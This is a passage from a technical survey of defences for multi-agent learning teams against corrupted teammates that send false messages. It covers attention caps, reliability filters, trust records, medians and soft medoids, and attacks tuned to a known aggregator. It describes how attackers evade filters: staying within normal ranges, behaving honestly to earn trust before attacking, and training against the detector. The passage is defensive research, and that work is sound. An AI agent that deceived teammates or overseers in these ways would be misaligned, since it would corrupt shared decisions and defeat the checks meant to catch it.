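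If all five values are independent and standard normal, the other four together add noise with a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.3 for the informed teammate's own contribution. The correlation between the informed teammate's value and the aggregate drops from almost 1 to 0.65. A weighted median is worse for a rare warning, because any cap below one half makes it return 0 when the informed teammate sends 1 and the others send 0.

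Attention often improves performance because it can favour one sender. TarMAC did better than CommNet's plain average on the harder traffic junction. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that MAGAT, an attention-based path-planning method, succeeded much more often than models with uniform weights when communication was limited. Uniform weights are the strictest possible cap, so a moderate cap would presumably reduce performance less.

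Spreading attention more widely may not reduce accuracy when several inputs contain the same information. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, found that image models concentrate on a few patches, and that adding noise can completely change which ones. They changed the model and its training to spread attention more widely. In one model, this reduced a standard measure of errors on distorted pictures from 46.1 to 43.7 and raised accuracy on clean pictures from 83.9% to 84.3%. The result may not apply to teammate messages, because neighbouring patches of a photograph usually show parts of the same object, while a scout may be the only agent that can see a danger.

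### Softer limits

A receiver can also weaken attention without a fixed cap on the weights. The table compares several ways to do this for five messages. The middle column assumes that, before any limit applies, honest messages score 0 and the corrupted message scores 5, while the last column allows any scores.

| Method | Corrupted weight at score 5 | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.97 | approaches 1 |
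| Cap, $c = 0.3$ | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Scores clipped to between −1 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Scores clipped to between −0.27 and 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Scores divided by a temperature of 10 | 0.29 | approaches 1 |

If every score lies between $-s$ and $s$, no weight can exceed $e^{2s}/(e^{2s} + n - 1)$, where $n$ is the number of senders. However, the same bound prevents the receiver from ignoring anyone. With five senders and scores between −0.27 and 0.27, no weight can exceed about 0.3, but every sender keeps at least about 13% of the weight, however irrelevant its message. Capping the weights directly at 0.3 gives the same maximum and still allows the receiver to reduce a sender's weight almost to zero.

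Raising the temperature means dividing all scores by a larger constant before the softmax, which makes the weights more equal. Gu and colleagues propose this defence for vision transformers. It probably helps there because pixel values have a limited range, which limits the scores a patch can produce. A corrupted teammate whose keys have no such limit can cancel a temperature of 10 by multiplying its key by 10. Raising the temperature is therefore useful only if the scores are also limited.

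Another option is sigmoid attention, which converts each score separately into a weight between 0 and 1, so a corrupted sender cannot reduce the weights of the others. In the example, the corrupted sender gets a weight of 0.99 and each honest teammate keeps 0.5, so the corrupted sender has a third of the total weight. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) recommends sigmoid attention for training stability instead, but also attributes the trouble with softmax to its normalization. Sigmoid weights do not sum to one, so the size of the aggregate varies with the number of senders. The values also still have to be clipped.

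Many attention models also use several heads, parallel attention calculations that each have their own queries and keys. In the word experiment by Varre and colleagues, changing one word reversed the prediction less often as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different words. That attacker could only replace one word with another, but a corrupted teammate that chooses its whole message can send a matching key to every head. Lovisotto and colleagues designed their attack on image classifiers to target all heads and layers at once.

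## Discounting messages by estimated reliability

A cap on attention limits an honest teammate with important news as much as it limits a liar. A reliability weight instead multiplies a message by a factor between 0 and 1, which the receiver calculates from evidence about that message or its sender. An honest scout can keep a weight near 1 while a liar's weight falls towards 0. But unlike a cap, which holds whatever the attacker does, a reliability weight is only as good as the evidence behind it, so a liar that passes the check has at least as much influence as an honest teammate.

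### Comparing messages from neighbouring agents

Mitchell and colleagues judge a message by how well it fits those from agents with overlapping views. The receiver calculates its weights in five steps:

1. Each agent's encoder outputs a normal distribution instead of a single vector. The message therefore contains a mean and a standard deviation for every entry.
2. A Gaussian process, which the team fits before deployment, predicts how strongly two agents' vectors should correlate, given their relative position.
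3. The receiver considers three hypotheses about each sender. A truthful message fits the predicted correlations. A plausible lie describes a scene that could exist but has nothing to do with the sender's surroundings. An implausible lie can be any vector at all.
4. The receiver assigns one hypothesis to each sender and calculates how well each combination explains all the messages together. With six agents and at most one liar, there are 13 combinations: one in which everyone is truthful and two for each possible liar.
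5. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each combination. Sender $j$'s weight $c_j$ is the total probability of the combinations in which $j$ is truthful. The receiver multiplies $j$'s message by $c_j$ and adds up the results.

If $Q$ is the joint distribution that the messages describe and $P_h$ is the one that combination $h$ predicts, then

$$P(h \mid \text{messages}) \propto P(h)\, e^{-D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_h)}, \qquad c_j = \sum_{h:\ j \text{ truthful}} P(h \mid \text{messages}),$$

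where $P(h)$ is the probability of $h$ before any messages arrive and $D_{KL}$ measures how far one distribution is from another.

In a simplified example, each message is one number, the receiver's own value is 1, and all values are standard normal. The receiver starts out 95% sure that its neighbour is truthful, and it considers only truth and plausible lies. The table gives the neighbour's calculated weight for illustration.

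| Expected correlation | Neighbour sends 1 | Neighbour sends −0.1 | Neighbour sends −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (close together) | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0 (no shared view) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When the two agents see nothing in common, the messages contain no evidence about the sender's reliability, so the weight stays at 0.95. A distant agent therefore keeps the influence it would lose under a median, even if its messages are false.

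### Results on the image task

Mitchell and colleagues tested the filter with six agents on the airplane-or-automobile task and compared it with two simpler filters. One discards any message longer than a fixed threshold. The other checks whether each message is plausible by itself and ignores correlations. They tuned the correlation-based filter to give honest agents an average weight of 0.9, and the others to give a similar average. The table shows accuracy in percent, with at most one attacker. A dash means the paper gives no separate figure.

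| Filter | No attacker | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 74.2 | 50.2 | 54.9 | – |
| Length threshold | 72.0 | 71.4 | 72.3 | 56.3 | – |
| Each message by itself | 74.5 | 72.7 | 73.3 | – | 54.0 |
| Correlations between messages | 76.2 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 63.5 |

All three filters stopped the naive attacker, whose messages are extreme. The cautious attacker's messages stayed within the normal range, so the length threshold gave it an average weight of 1.00, the same as with no filter. Both simpler filters also gave the faulty agent a weight of about 0.95, which is more than honest agents received on average. Only the correlation-based filter reliably detected the faulty agent and the cautious attacker.

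The filter did not reliably detect the omniscient attacker, which had trained against it. It removed only 15% of the extra loss (the error measure used in training) that this attacker's messages caused. Even so, accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 50.2% under an unrestricted attack, because the attacker had to send smaller lies to get past the filter. In the example above, a nearby neighbour that should send about 0.9 can send −0.1 and keep a weight of 0.76, but if it sends −1, it gets almost no weight.

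The filter also needs an upper limit on the number of liars. In a second test, eight agents faced one to three cautious attackers:

| Actual attackers | Limit of 1 | Limit of 2 | Limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.8 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| 2 | 57.8 | 74.8 | 73.7 |
| 3 | 52.2 | 53.6 | 70.7 |

If the limit is too low, the receiver treats at least one liar as truthful in every combination it considers. Setting it too high lowers accuracy by only a point or two here, so a cautious designer would choose a high limit. The main drawback is the extra computation, since eight agents have 17 combinations with a limit of one and 577 with a limit of three.

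### Why no filter can catch every attacker

Mitchell and colleagues argue that no filter can catch every possible attacker while leaving an honest team almost unaffected. A capable attacker can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to, so a filter that accepts honest messages must at some point accept the attacker's too. At the extreme, the attacker sends exactly what an honest agent would, which is undetectable but also harmless.

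They therefore propose judging a filter by how much damage the strongest undetected attack can do, rather than by how many attackers it catches. By this standard, the correlation-based filter is useful even against the omniscient attacker. But their figure comes from one attacker, a small neural network trained to alter messages, and a better-trained one might do more damage.

The filter also relies on correlations the team learned in training. If the environment changes so that neighbouring views no longer match as expected, the receiver may discount honest messages.

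### Separate action preferences for each message

In ADMAC, the method from *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, the receiver checks each message against its own past and current observations, so it doesn't need senders' positions or overlapping messages.

In an ordinary policy network, halving a message doesn't necessarily halve its effect, and may even increase it. ADMAC avoids this by keeping the messages separate until the last step. The receiver's own memory $h$ produces a base vector $b(h)$ with one preference score per action. Each message $m_j$, together with the current observation $o$, produces another such vector, $g(o, m_j)$. The receiver adds them up using reliability weights $w_j$ and turns the total $v$ into probabilities:

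$$v = b(h) + \sum_j w_j\, g(o, m_j), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{v_k}}{\sum_l e^{v_l}} .$$

Suppose a receiver is undecided between gas and brake, and a false message with a weight of 1 adds 3 to the score for gas. The probability of gas rises from 50% to 95%. If the receiver instead gives the message a weight of 0.1, the probability rises only to 57%.

The paper proves that lowering the weight always has this kind of effect on the action that a message recommends most. Let $u$ be the total preference vector without the message, $g$ the message's own vector, $w$ its weight, and $k$ the action with the highest score in $g$. Then

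$$p_k = \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{u_l - u_k}\, e^{w(g_l - g_k)}} .$$

Because $g_l - g_k$ is never positive, the denominator shrinks as $w$ grows, so $p_k$ rises with $w$. By the same argument, the probability of the action that the message recommends least falls as $w$ grows. The probability of an action in between may rise and then fall.

The proof doesn't limit the size of the effect. If a message's vector contains a score of 50, a weight of 0.1 reduces it to 5, which is still enough to make one of two equally good actions 99% likely. Clipping the preference vectors would limit the effect. Adding separate vectors also prevents the policy from using one message to interpret another, although this didn't reduce performance in the paper's tests.

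A second network, the reliability estimator, calculates $w_j$ from the message and the receiver's memory and current observation. In its training data, a message is labelled reliable if it gives an above-average score to the best action, regardless of who sent it. The best action is the one the receiver would most likely have chosen if nobody had tampered with the messages. An altered message can therefore be labelled reliable and an honest one unreliable. The training set contained about 300,000 examples, including random messages and messages designed to make the best action less likely.

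*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* tests ADMAC on three tasks with five agents each. An attacker alters each message with a probability of up to 0.3. The attacks add random noise, use the most harmful of ten random messages, or take one or five gradient steps. The table describes the tasks and gives the estimator's recall (the share of the target class it finds) and precision (the share of its positive judgements that are correct).

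| Task | What agents report | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food Collector | locations of food that other agents need | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Predator Prey | learned messages that help everyone reach one fixed prey | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Treasure Hunt | learned messages about a treasure that only the sender can locate | 0.79 | 0.76 |

ADMAC performed better overall than undefended TarMAC, training against attacks, and AME. AME did badly even without an attack, because it outvotes an agent that is the only one with a piece of information. The test attacks were only partly new to ADMAC, as opposed to entirely new as intended, because its estimator had also trained on a gradient attack with the same goal.

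The estimator did worst in Treasure Hunt, where the receiver can't see the treasure and so has little to check a report against. The paper lists this as a limitation. The experimenters knew the correct labels, so they could also simulate a perfect estimator. With it, the team did better under attack than with the real one, and the improvement was larger where the real estimator was less accurate. The separate preference vectors therefore work as intended, and the hard part is getting evidence about which messages are reliable.

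### Keeping a record of each sender

Neither method keeps a record of how reliable each sender has been. Mitchell and colleagues compare messages from a single step, and ADMAC's memory contains only the receiver's own observations. A teammate's lie therefore doesn't lower the estimated reliability of its next message.

Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, do keep a record, though for a simpler task. Their robots repeatedly average numbers with their neighbours to agree on one value, such as a common speed for two merging lines of cars. With each transmission from robot $j$, robot $i$ obtains a trust observation $\alpha_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 from the physical radio signal. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) describes the same kind of observation,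 in which 1/2 means no information. Robot $i$ keeps a running total,

$$\beta_{ij}(t) = \sum_{s=0}^{t}\left(\alpha_{ij}(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The agent gives equal weight to itself and to every neighbour whose total is at least zero, and ignores the rest. If honest observations average $\tfrac12 + E$, the probability of wrongly ignoring an honest neighbour after $t$ observations is at most $e^{-2E^2t}$. The probability of wrongly trusting a malicious neighbour has a similar bound.

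Estimating reliability can take many observations when each one is only weakly informative. In Ballotta and colleagues' simulation, trust observations averaged 0.6 for honest cars and 0.43 for malicious ones. The bounds guarantee an error below 5% only after 150 observations of an honest car and 294 of a malicious one. A normal approximation suggests about 19 and 47 would be enough.

To limit the damage in the meantime, each robot also gives its starting value a weight that fades over time. A slow fade keeps the final agreement closer to what honest robots would have reached alone, but delays that agreement. In the simulation, ten cars in two lines had to agree on a speed despite three malicious vehicles. A gradual fade worked better than ignoring everyone for 50 steps and then relying on the record, because 50 steps was slightly too short to identify every sender. A receiver of learned messages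 could similarly rely on its own observation until it has enough evidence about its teammates, but a car crossing a junction may have to act before then.

Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*, distrust every link until there is good evidence for it. The receiver calculates a range for each link's average trust value, called a confidence sequence, and updates it with each observation. With 95% probability, the range contains the true average at all steps. With an ordinary 95% confidence interval, the chance of at least one error would grow with repeated checks. The receiver accepts messages from a link only when the whole range is above 1/2.

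A test of this method used five honest wheeled robots that had to agree on a heading. Three malicious robots each posed as two additional ones, so the honest robots faced nine malicious identities. In 35 recorded trials, the receivers never trusted a malicious link. An earlier trust-based method let in an average of 70.3 malicious messages per trial before it excluded them all, and the robots then agreed on a heading outside the honest range every time. However, the newer method was slower to start. It needed about 21 observations per link before the trusted links connected all the honest robots, and about 40 to classify every link correctly. The earlier method connected the honest robots after fewer than two.

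Evidence from the radio signal lets a receiver give different weights to two messages with identical contents. It works even when most senders are malicious, a case where a median fails. But the signal shows only who is transmitting and from where, not whether the message is true. In the heading experiment, the receivers looked for identities whose signals came from the same direction. A corrupted teammate using its own radio and name would presumably pass this test no matter how much it lied.

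### Earning trust before an attack

An attacker can also exploit the record by behaving well between attacks. In the car simulation, an honest transmission adds 0.1 to a sender's total on average, while a malicious one subtracts 0.071. If an attacker's transmissions look honest whenever it isn't attacking, it can build up a total of 10 over 100 steps and then attack for about 140 steps before the total reaches zero. It could also attack at random in up to 58% of steps without its average total falling. These calculations are illustrative, but they show why *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions (Extended Version)* (2024) concludes that a constant threshold fails against intermittent attacks.

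In *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks*, Akgün, Aydın and colleagues (2025) compare each neighbour with the most trusted one instead of a fixed threshold. The receiver excludes a neighbour whose total is too far below the highest. The permitted gap grows slightly faster than $\sqrt{t}$, which leaves room for chance differences between honest neighbours. An attacker that strikes at a constant rate falls behind in proportion to $t$, so the receiver eventually excludes it, even if it strikes in far fewer than 58% of steps.

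The guarantee still requires attacks to be frequent enough. It covers an attacker whose probability of attacking at step $t$ falls as $1/(t+1)^c$, with $c$ below 1/2. At $c = 1/2$, just outside the guarantee, the attacker would attack about 200 times in 10,000 steps. One false report at the right moment may be enough to cause a collision, and past behaviour cannot rule that out.

Kaminsky and colleagues assume that the set of compromised links never changes, and describe attacks that start or stop as an open problem. A teammate that behaves honestly for the first 40 observations would probably gain full access. The receiver could discard old observations so that credit for good behaviour doesn't build up indefinitely, but a shorter record makes it harder to tell honest senders from malicious ones.

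### Cutting links to flagged agents

A sender's actions are also evidence of its reliability. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) uses them to find corrupted agents among simulated traffic lights, each of which controls one intersection and exchanges learned messages with its neighbours. After a test run, the detector summarizes how each agent moved between situations and actions, and combines this summary with statistics on which neighbours' messages the agent's communication network selected. The Isolation Forest algorithm then ranks the agents by how unusual they are. It repeatedly splits the data at random, and an agent that ends up alone after few splits counts as suspicious.

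The system can then set the attention entries for flagged agents to zero, which is equivalent to giving them a reliability weight of 0 and everyone else a weight of 1. This excludes all of a flagged agent's messages, including any true ones.

Detection worked well against some attacks and hardly at all against others. The table gives the probability that the detector ranks a random corrupted agent above a random honest one (0.5 is chance), averaged over runs with 10%, 20% and 30% of agents corrupted.

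| Attack | 25 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted observations | 0.636 | 0.571 |
| Random noise in observations | 0.488 | 0.541 |
| Same action every time | 0.592 | 0.905 |
| Several agents coordinate their actions | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| Average | 0.581 | 0.727 |

The best results were higher, reaching 0.982 on the larger grid when 10% of agents coordinated or always took the same action. On the smaller grid, a variant that used only the agents' behaviour reached 0.917 against a 10% coordinated attack, and another variant reached 0.843 when 10% of agents had inverted observations. A simple check for consistent messages on the smaller grid averaged 0.632 over the three attacks for which Murimi reports it, about the same as the combined detector's 0.612.

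The detector still made errors with a score of 0.982. Murimi told it what share of the agents was corrupted, which a real team wouldn't know in advance, so with 10 corrupted agents out of 100 it flagged exactly 10. On average, about two of those were honest, and about two corrupted agents went undetected. Cutting the links failed to meet Murimi's own criteria for success across all conditions, and in one test with random noise it did statistically significant harm. Murimi therefore treats link cutting as preliminary and bases the paper's main claims on detection alone.

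These attacks altered what agents observed or did, and the detector looks mainly for changes in behaviour. The corrupted sender that Xue and colleagues describe keeps its old action policy and changes only its messages, so its behaviour would give little evidence of the attack. An attacker could also behave normally throughout the test run and start lying afterwards.

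## Training a team through a robust aggregator

A designer can put a median into a team that has already learned to communicate, or train the team with the median from the start. Mitchell and colleagues measured a large loss of coverage when they replaced a trained team's aggregator with a median. Those agents had never trained with a median, so the result is weak evidence about a team whose encoders and policy have adapted to one. Whether such a team would do better depends on what it can learn through a median.

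### Where the training signal goes

Training adjusts each encoder using the gradient of the team's loss with respect to that encoder's message. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the aggregate, a plain average of $n$ messages gives every sender a gradient of $g/n$.

Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* that sorting is differentiable wherever no values tie, and that each sorted value depends on only one input. The median therefore passes all of $g_k$ to the sender of the middle value in coordinate $k$, or half to each of the two middle senders if $n$ is even. The trimmed mean passes $g_k/(n-2b)$ to each of the $n-2b$ senders whose values remain after trimming. The table shows each sender's share for five messages of three numbers.

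| Sender | Message | Average | Trimmed mean, $b=1$ | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, −0.6, 1.2) | (1/5, 1/5, 1/5) | (1/3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| B | (−1.1, 0.2, 0.5) | (1/5, 1/5, 1/5) | (0, 1/3, 1/3) | (0, 1, 0) |
| C | (0.8, 1.5, −0.4) | (1/5, 1/5, 1/5) | (1/3, 0, 1/3) | (0, 0, 0) |
| D | (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) | (1/5, 1/5, 1/5) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1, 0, 1) |
| E | (2.0, 0.9, −1.3) | (1/5, 1/5, 1/5) | (0, 1/3, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

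With the median, three of the five senders learn nothing from this step. The signal can also switch abruptly from one sender to another. If A's first entry rose from 0.3 to 0.41, A would replace D as the median and get the whole signal for that coordinate.

Clipping is gentler. If a message lies at distance $r > \tau$ from the centre, in the direction of the unit vector $u$, the derivative of the clipped difference is

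$$\frac{\tau}{r}\left(I - uu^{\top}\right).$$

When a message is clipped, its sender gets a weaker training signal about the message's direction and none about its length. With the centre at zero and $\tau = 2$, only E's message, of length 2.55, is long enough to be clipped. E keeps 78% of its usual signal for changes of direction.

Sparse gradients may not matter much by themselves. If all five senders are equally likely to supply the median, each gets the full gradient a fifth of the time, instead of a fifth of the gradient every time as with a mean. The gradient is the same on average but noisier. Agents that share one encoder, as Mitchell and colleagues' agents do, also pool their gradients.

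### What a team might learn

The larger problem is that messages with rare content are especially likely to get a zero derivative, because they are usually at one end of the sorted list. When a scout sends 1 as a warning and its four teammates send 0, the median's derivative with respect to the scout's entry is zero, so the scout's encoder gets no training signal from the warning. This follows from the formulas, but its effect on a trained team is conjecture.

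One plausible effect is that encoders drift towards content that several teammates can observe, because only such content gets through. This would make the second premise of the transfer argument, that honest messages are alike, more nearly true. Suppose each entry is the sum of a part that all teammates share and a part private to the sender. Only the private part adds to the honest spread. If training reduced its standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, an attacker's expected shift of the median would fall from 0.30 to 0.03, but the messages would also contain much less that the receiver couldn't get from someone else. (Shrinking whole messages tenfold would achieve nothing if the policy learned to multiply the aggregate by ten.)

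The teams that Ma and colleagues retrained spread their communication over more channels, which is some evidence that teams can learn redundancy. But training can't make four agents report what only one of them saw. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) studied language-model agents that each held different evidence and passed their internal states to a coordinator. Removing one essential agent's contribution changed 10 of 21 correct answers. Because honest agents can be outliers, Brito and Baquero treat robust aggregation rules only as a source of baselines and diagnostics.

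A median can preserve private information, though. Suppose a team of five senders reserves one message entry for each sender. In each entry, two of the other four always send 1 and two always send −1. The median of −1, −1, 1, 1 and $x$ is $x$ for any $x$ between −1 and 1, so the receiver gets all five reports unchanged.

This code removes much of the median's protection. A corrupted sender that changes its 1 to −1 forces the entry to −1 whatever the honest agent reports, and it can erase every teammate's report in the same way. Gradient descent may never find such a code, because the agents sending 1 and −1 get no training signal. But the example shows that training without attackers can favour a code that makes a median less protective.

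The team might also stop using messages. If the median removes most of their information, the policy learns to rely on the agent's own observation. The gradient with respect to the aggregate then shrinks, the encoders improve more slowly, and the messages become even less useful. This is also conjecture, but comparing the team with one that never communicates could test it.

### The soft medoid

A smoother rule can send some signal to every sender. The medoid, the message with the smallest total distance to the others, has the same problem as the median, since only the selected message gets a gradient. Geisler and colleagues replace the selection with a weighted average:

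$$a = \sum_i s_i m_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{-D_i/T}}{\sum_q e^{-D_q/T}}, \qquad D_i = \sum_j \|m_j - m_i\| .$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, this soft medoid becomes the medoid. As $T$ grows, it approaches the plain average.

The soft medoid has the same breakdown point as the median at every finite temperature. To see why, put all $n-f$ honest messages at the origin and $f$ corrupted ones together at distance $p$. An honest message's total distance is $fp$, and a corrupted one's is $(n-f)p$. The ratio of a corrupted weight to an honest one is therefore

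$$e^{-(n-2f)p/T} .$$

If $n > 2f$, this falls faster than $p$ grows, so the contribution of the corrupted messages goes to zero as $p$ goes to infinity. Geisler and colleagues extend the proof to cases where the honest messages differ from one another.

The breakdown point doesn't measure how much harm a nearer corrupted message can do. With one corrupted message in five, the most damaging distance in this example is about $0.36T$, which moves the output by $0.028T$, so doubling the temperature $T$ doubles the possible damage. The next table gives illustrative calculations for the honest values 0.3, −1.1, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.1.

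| Temperature | Weight of the honest −1.1, no attacker | Highest output one corrupted sender can force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 21% | 0.56 |
| 100 | 25% | 3.0 |
| Plain average | 25% | no limit |

A temperature of 10 works well here, because the unusual honest value keeps most of its weight and so most of its direct training signal. The right temperature depends on the scale of the messages, and longer or more numerous messages need a higher one.

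At $T = 10$, the soft medoid of the scout's 1 and four 0s is 0.16. Every $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule must return 0 for those messages, so the soft medoid doesn't satisfy that definition despite its high breakdown point. A lone warning therefore still affects the soft medoid's output, whether the warning is true or false.

Geisler and colleagues tested it in graph neural networks that classify scientific papers by combining information from the papers linked to them by citations. They trained each network with its aggregator in place. The robustness score below adds up, over attacks of different sizes, the share of papers that the model classifies correctly and provably still would after that many links had changed. (The proofs apply to a version of each network that takes a vote over randomly altered links.)

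| Aggregator | Accuracy | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 83.5% | 1.98 |
| Median | 80.1% | 2.38 |
| Soft medoid, $T = 1$ | 82.3% | 4.31 |
| Soft medoid, $T = 0.5$ | 79.5% | 5.07 |
| Soft medoid, $T = 0.2$ | 77.0% | 5.60 |
| Medoid | 72.4% | 4.05 |

Lowering the temperature to about 0.2 increased robustness but reduced accuracy, and lowering it further didn't help. At $T = 1$, the soft medoid was both more accurate and more robust than the median. However, as robustness to false links increased, robustness to changes in the papers' own features decreased. That is a concern for teams, because a corrupted teammate changes the content of its message. The method worked best for papers with many neighbours, and Geisler and colleagues suspect that outliers are hard to tell from honest data when there are only a few inputs.

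### Differentiable sorting

Another option is to smooth the sort, which Blondel and colleagues do with a parameter $\varepsilon$. Their soft sort becomes the ordinary one as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, and with quadratic smoothing, every entry of the sorted list approaches the average as $\varepsilon$ grows. The middle entry of the soft sort is a soft median, which can pass gradients to several senders.

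This soft median is not robust to large values. According to their formulas, quadratic smoothing leaves the sorted list unchanged when neighbouring values differ by at most $1/\varepsilon$, but blends values across wider gaps, and an attacker can make a gap as wide as it likes. With the honest values above, a corrupted value of 49.6 and $\varepsilon = 1$, the sorted list becomes 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, so the soft median is 10, the same as the plain average. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the soft median for the same values is 0.4, but a corrupted value of 1,000 raises it to 200, which is again the average.

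So for any fixed $\varepsilon$, one sender can move this soft median without limit unless the receiver clips the values first. The soft medoid is safer because it gives a message less weight the farther it is from the others.

Later work has concentrated on speed. *LapSum* (2025) uses one method for ranking, sorting and selection, and takes about as long as an ordinary sort. *Fast LapSum* (2026) extends the selection step to millions of scores. Geisler and colleagues found a median based on soft sorting too slow for their graphs, but speed hardly matters with five messages.

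### Medians in graph networks and 3D recognition

In citation networks, training through a median need not reduce accuracy when there is no attack. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) first showed in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* that the usual weighted mean is fragile. Adding one false link was enough to change the predicted class of about 80% of the papers in one network and 85% in another. They then trained networks with a median or a trimmed mean instead. On four datasets, accuracy without an attack stayed within about 1.2 percentage points of the accuracy with the weighted mean.

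Robustness improved on all four datasets. The robustness score multiplies the accuracy under one to five false or deleted links by the number of links and adds the results, so the maximum is 15. When the attack changed a paper's own links, the median raised the score from 2.05 to 4.59 on one dataset and from 1.14 to 3.71 on another. The attack was an existing one with its default settings, and it was not designed to defeat medians.

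A median works unusually well on these networks because most papers' neighbours belong to the same class as the paper. Their messages are therefore redundant even before training, unlike those in a team with one scout, and this redundancy may explain why the median loses so little.

In networks that recognize 3D objects from clouds of points, combining the points' features with a median stopped almost all single-point attacks but lowered accuracy when there was no attack. Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, compared ways of combining the features of about a thousand points. An attack that moved one point succeeded 98.7% of the time when the network took the maximum in each coordinate, 44.8% with the average and 0.9% with the median. Without an attack, accuracy was 87.1% with the maximum, 83.8% with the average and 74.5% with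 the median.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020), Sun, Koenig and colleagues trained the same kind of network on attacked examples. This time the median gave the best accuracy on clean data, 84.6%, but the worst under attack, 7.5%, compared with 25.1% for a sum. They attribute this to the median slowing the search for harmful examples, so that the network trains on weak ones. Their attack could also move every point slightly, and a median offers no guarantee when all its inputs are corrupted.

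A rule that sorts the values and learns a weight for each position gave better results. It gives every point a gradient, and it reached 82.8% on clean data and 29.8% under attack. The trimmed mean is a special case with zero weights at both ends. But a team that learned such weights might put some weight on the extremes, and one corrupted sender could then move the aggregate without limit.

### Separating the swap from the rule

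No experiment since 2024 appears to have trained a communicating team through a median or trimmed mean of its run-time messages. A simple experiment would train one team with the average and another with the median, keep everything else the same, and test both teams with both aggregators.

| Trained with | Tested with | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | normal performance |
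| Average | Median | performance after a swap |
| Median | Median | performance after adapting to the median |
| Median | Average | how much the team depends on the median |

In the coverage task, the swap lowered early coverage from 71.9% to 50.9%. If a team trained with the median reached 70%, nearly all of that loss came from the mismatch between training and testing. If it reached only 52%, the median itself caused the loss. A third team, trained without communication, would show whether the median team had learned to ignore its messages. The test should also include situations in which only one agent sees the danger, since a loss there could be missed in the overall averages.

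Two studies come close to this design. In *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026), agents pooled updates while learning one set of action values. With averaging, learning converged when there were no attackers but became useless when 0.1% of the updates were corrupted. With the robust aggregator, learning stayed stable. The comparison changed only the aggregator, so it isolates the aggregator's effect, but for training updates, which have a common target.

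Hou and colleagues come closer to testing a swap. They put their robust attention into a trained language model, which then reached 39.2% accuracy under attack. Fine-tuning the ordinary model on attacked text gave 42.1%, and combining both gave 56.8%. The combination also recovered most of the one point of normal accuracy lost in the swap. But the fine-tuning used attacked text, so the improvement could come from adapting to the robust attention or from training against the attack.

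For teams, each of the four combinations needs its own attacker, and a weak attacker could reverse the ranking. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the network with the median was the most accurate under a one-step attack, at 77.6%, but the least accurate under one 200-step attack, at 14.5%. A gradient-based attacker gets the same zero gradients through the median as an honest encoder does, so if it starts with a huge value, it has no gradient to follow.

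## Attacks optimized against a known aggregator and receiver

The fourth premise of the transfer argument is that a small error in the aggregate cannot change the receiver's action much. This may be true of a typical error, but an attacker who knows the receiver's policy can pick the most harmful error the aggregator allows.

### Judging a defence by its strongest attacker

A white-box attacker knows the team's encoder, aggregator and policy, including every trained weight. The strongest version also knows what the receiver observes and what the honest teammates send at the current step. The omniscient attacker that Mitchell and colleagues trained against their own filter comes close to that version.

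A corrupted teammate may already know much about the aggregator and receiver from its own copy of the team's network. A defence that withstands a white-box attacker should also withstand attackers who know less, so a white-box attack is the most informative test a designer can run.

However, an attack that does little harm may just be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to test them with adapted attacks. They conclude that such tests can't be automated, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

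### The box of reachable medians

With four honest messages and one corrupted message, the median in each coordinate is the corrupted value clipped to the interval between the second and third smallest honest values, $h_{(2)}$ and $h_{(3)}$. The attacker can therefore set the median to any value in that interval, but cannot move it outside.

A corrupted sender chooses each entry of its message freely, so the reachable medians form a box with one such interval per coordinate. For an odd number $n$ of messages, $f$ of them corrupted, the interval in each coordinate is

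$$\left[\,h_{(m-f)},\; h_{(m)}\right], \qquad m = \frac{n+1}{2}.$$

The $f$ corrupted senders can reach any point in the box by all sending that point. With two corrupted messages out of five, the box covers the whole range of the three honest values.

The reachable set for the trimmed mean is also a box. With five messages and $b = 1$, its interval in each coordinate runs from the average of the three smallest honest values to the average of the three largest. The expected width of each interval is 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 for the median. With centred clipping, the reachable set is a ball of radius $\tau/5$.

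The attacker then has to find the vector in the box that makes the policy act worst. If it sends that vector, every entry lies between two honest values, so checking entries individually won't expose it. The attacker has to know the honest messages to aim for a point inside the box, but it can reach a corner without knowing them by sending a very high or very low value in each entry.

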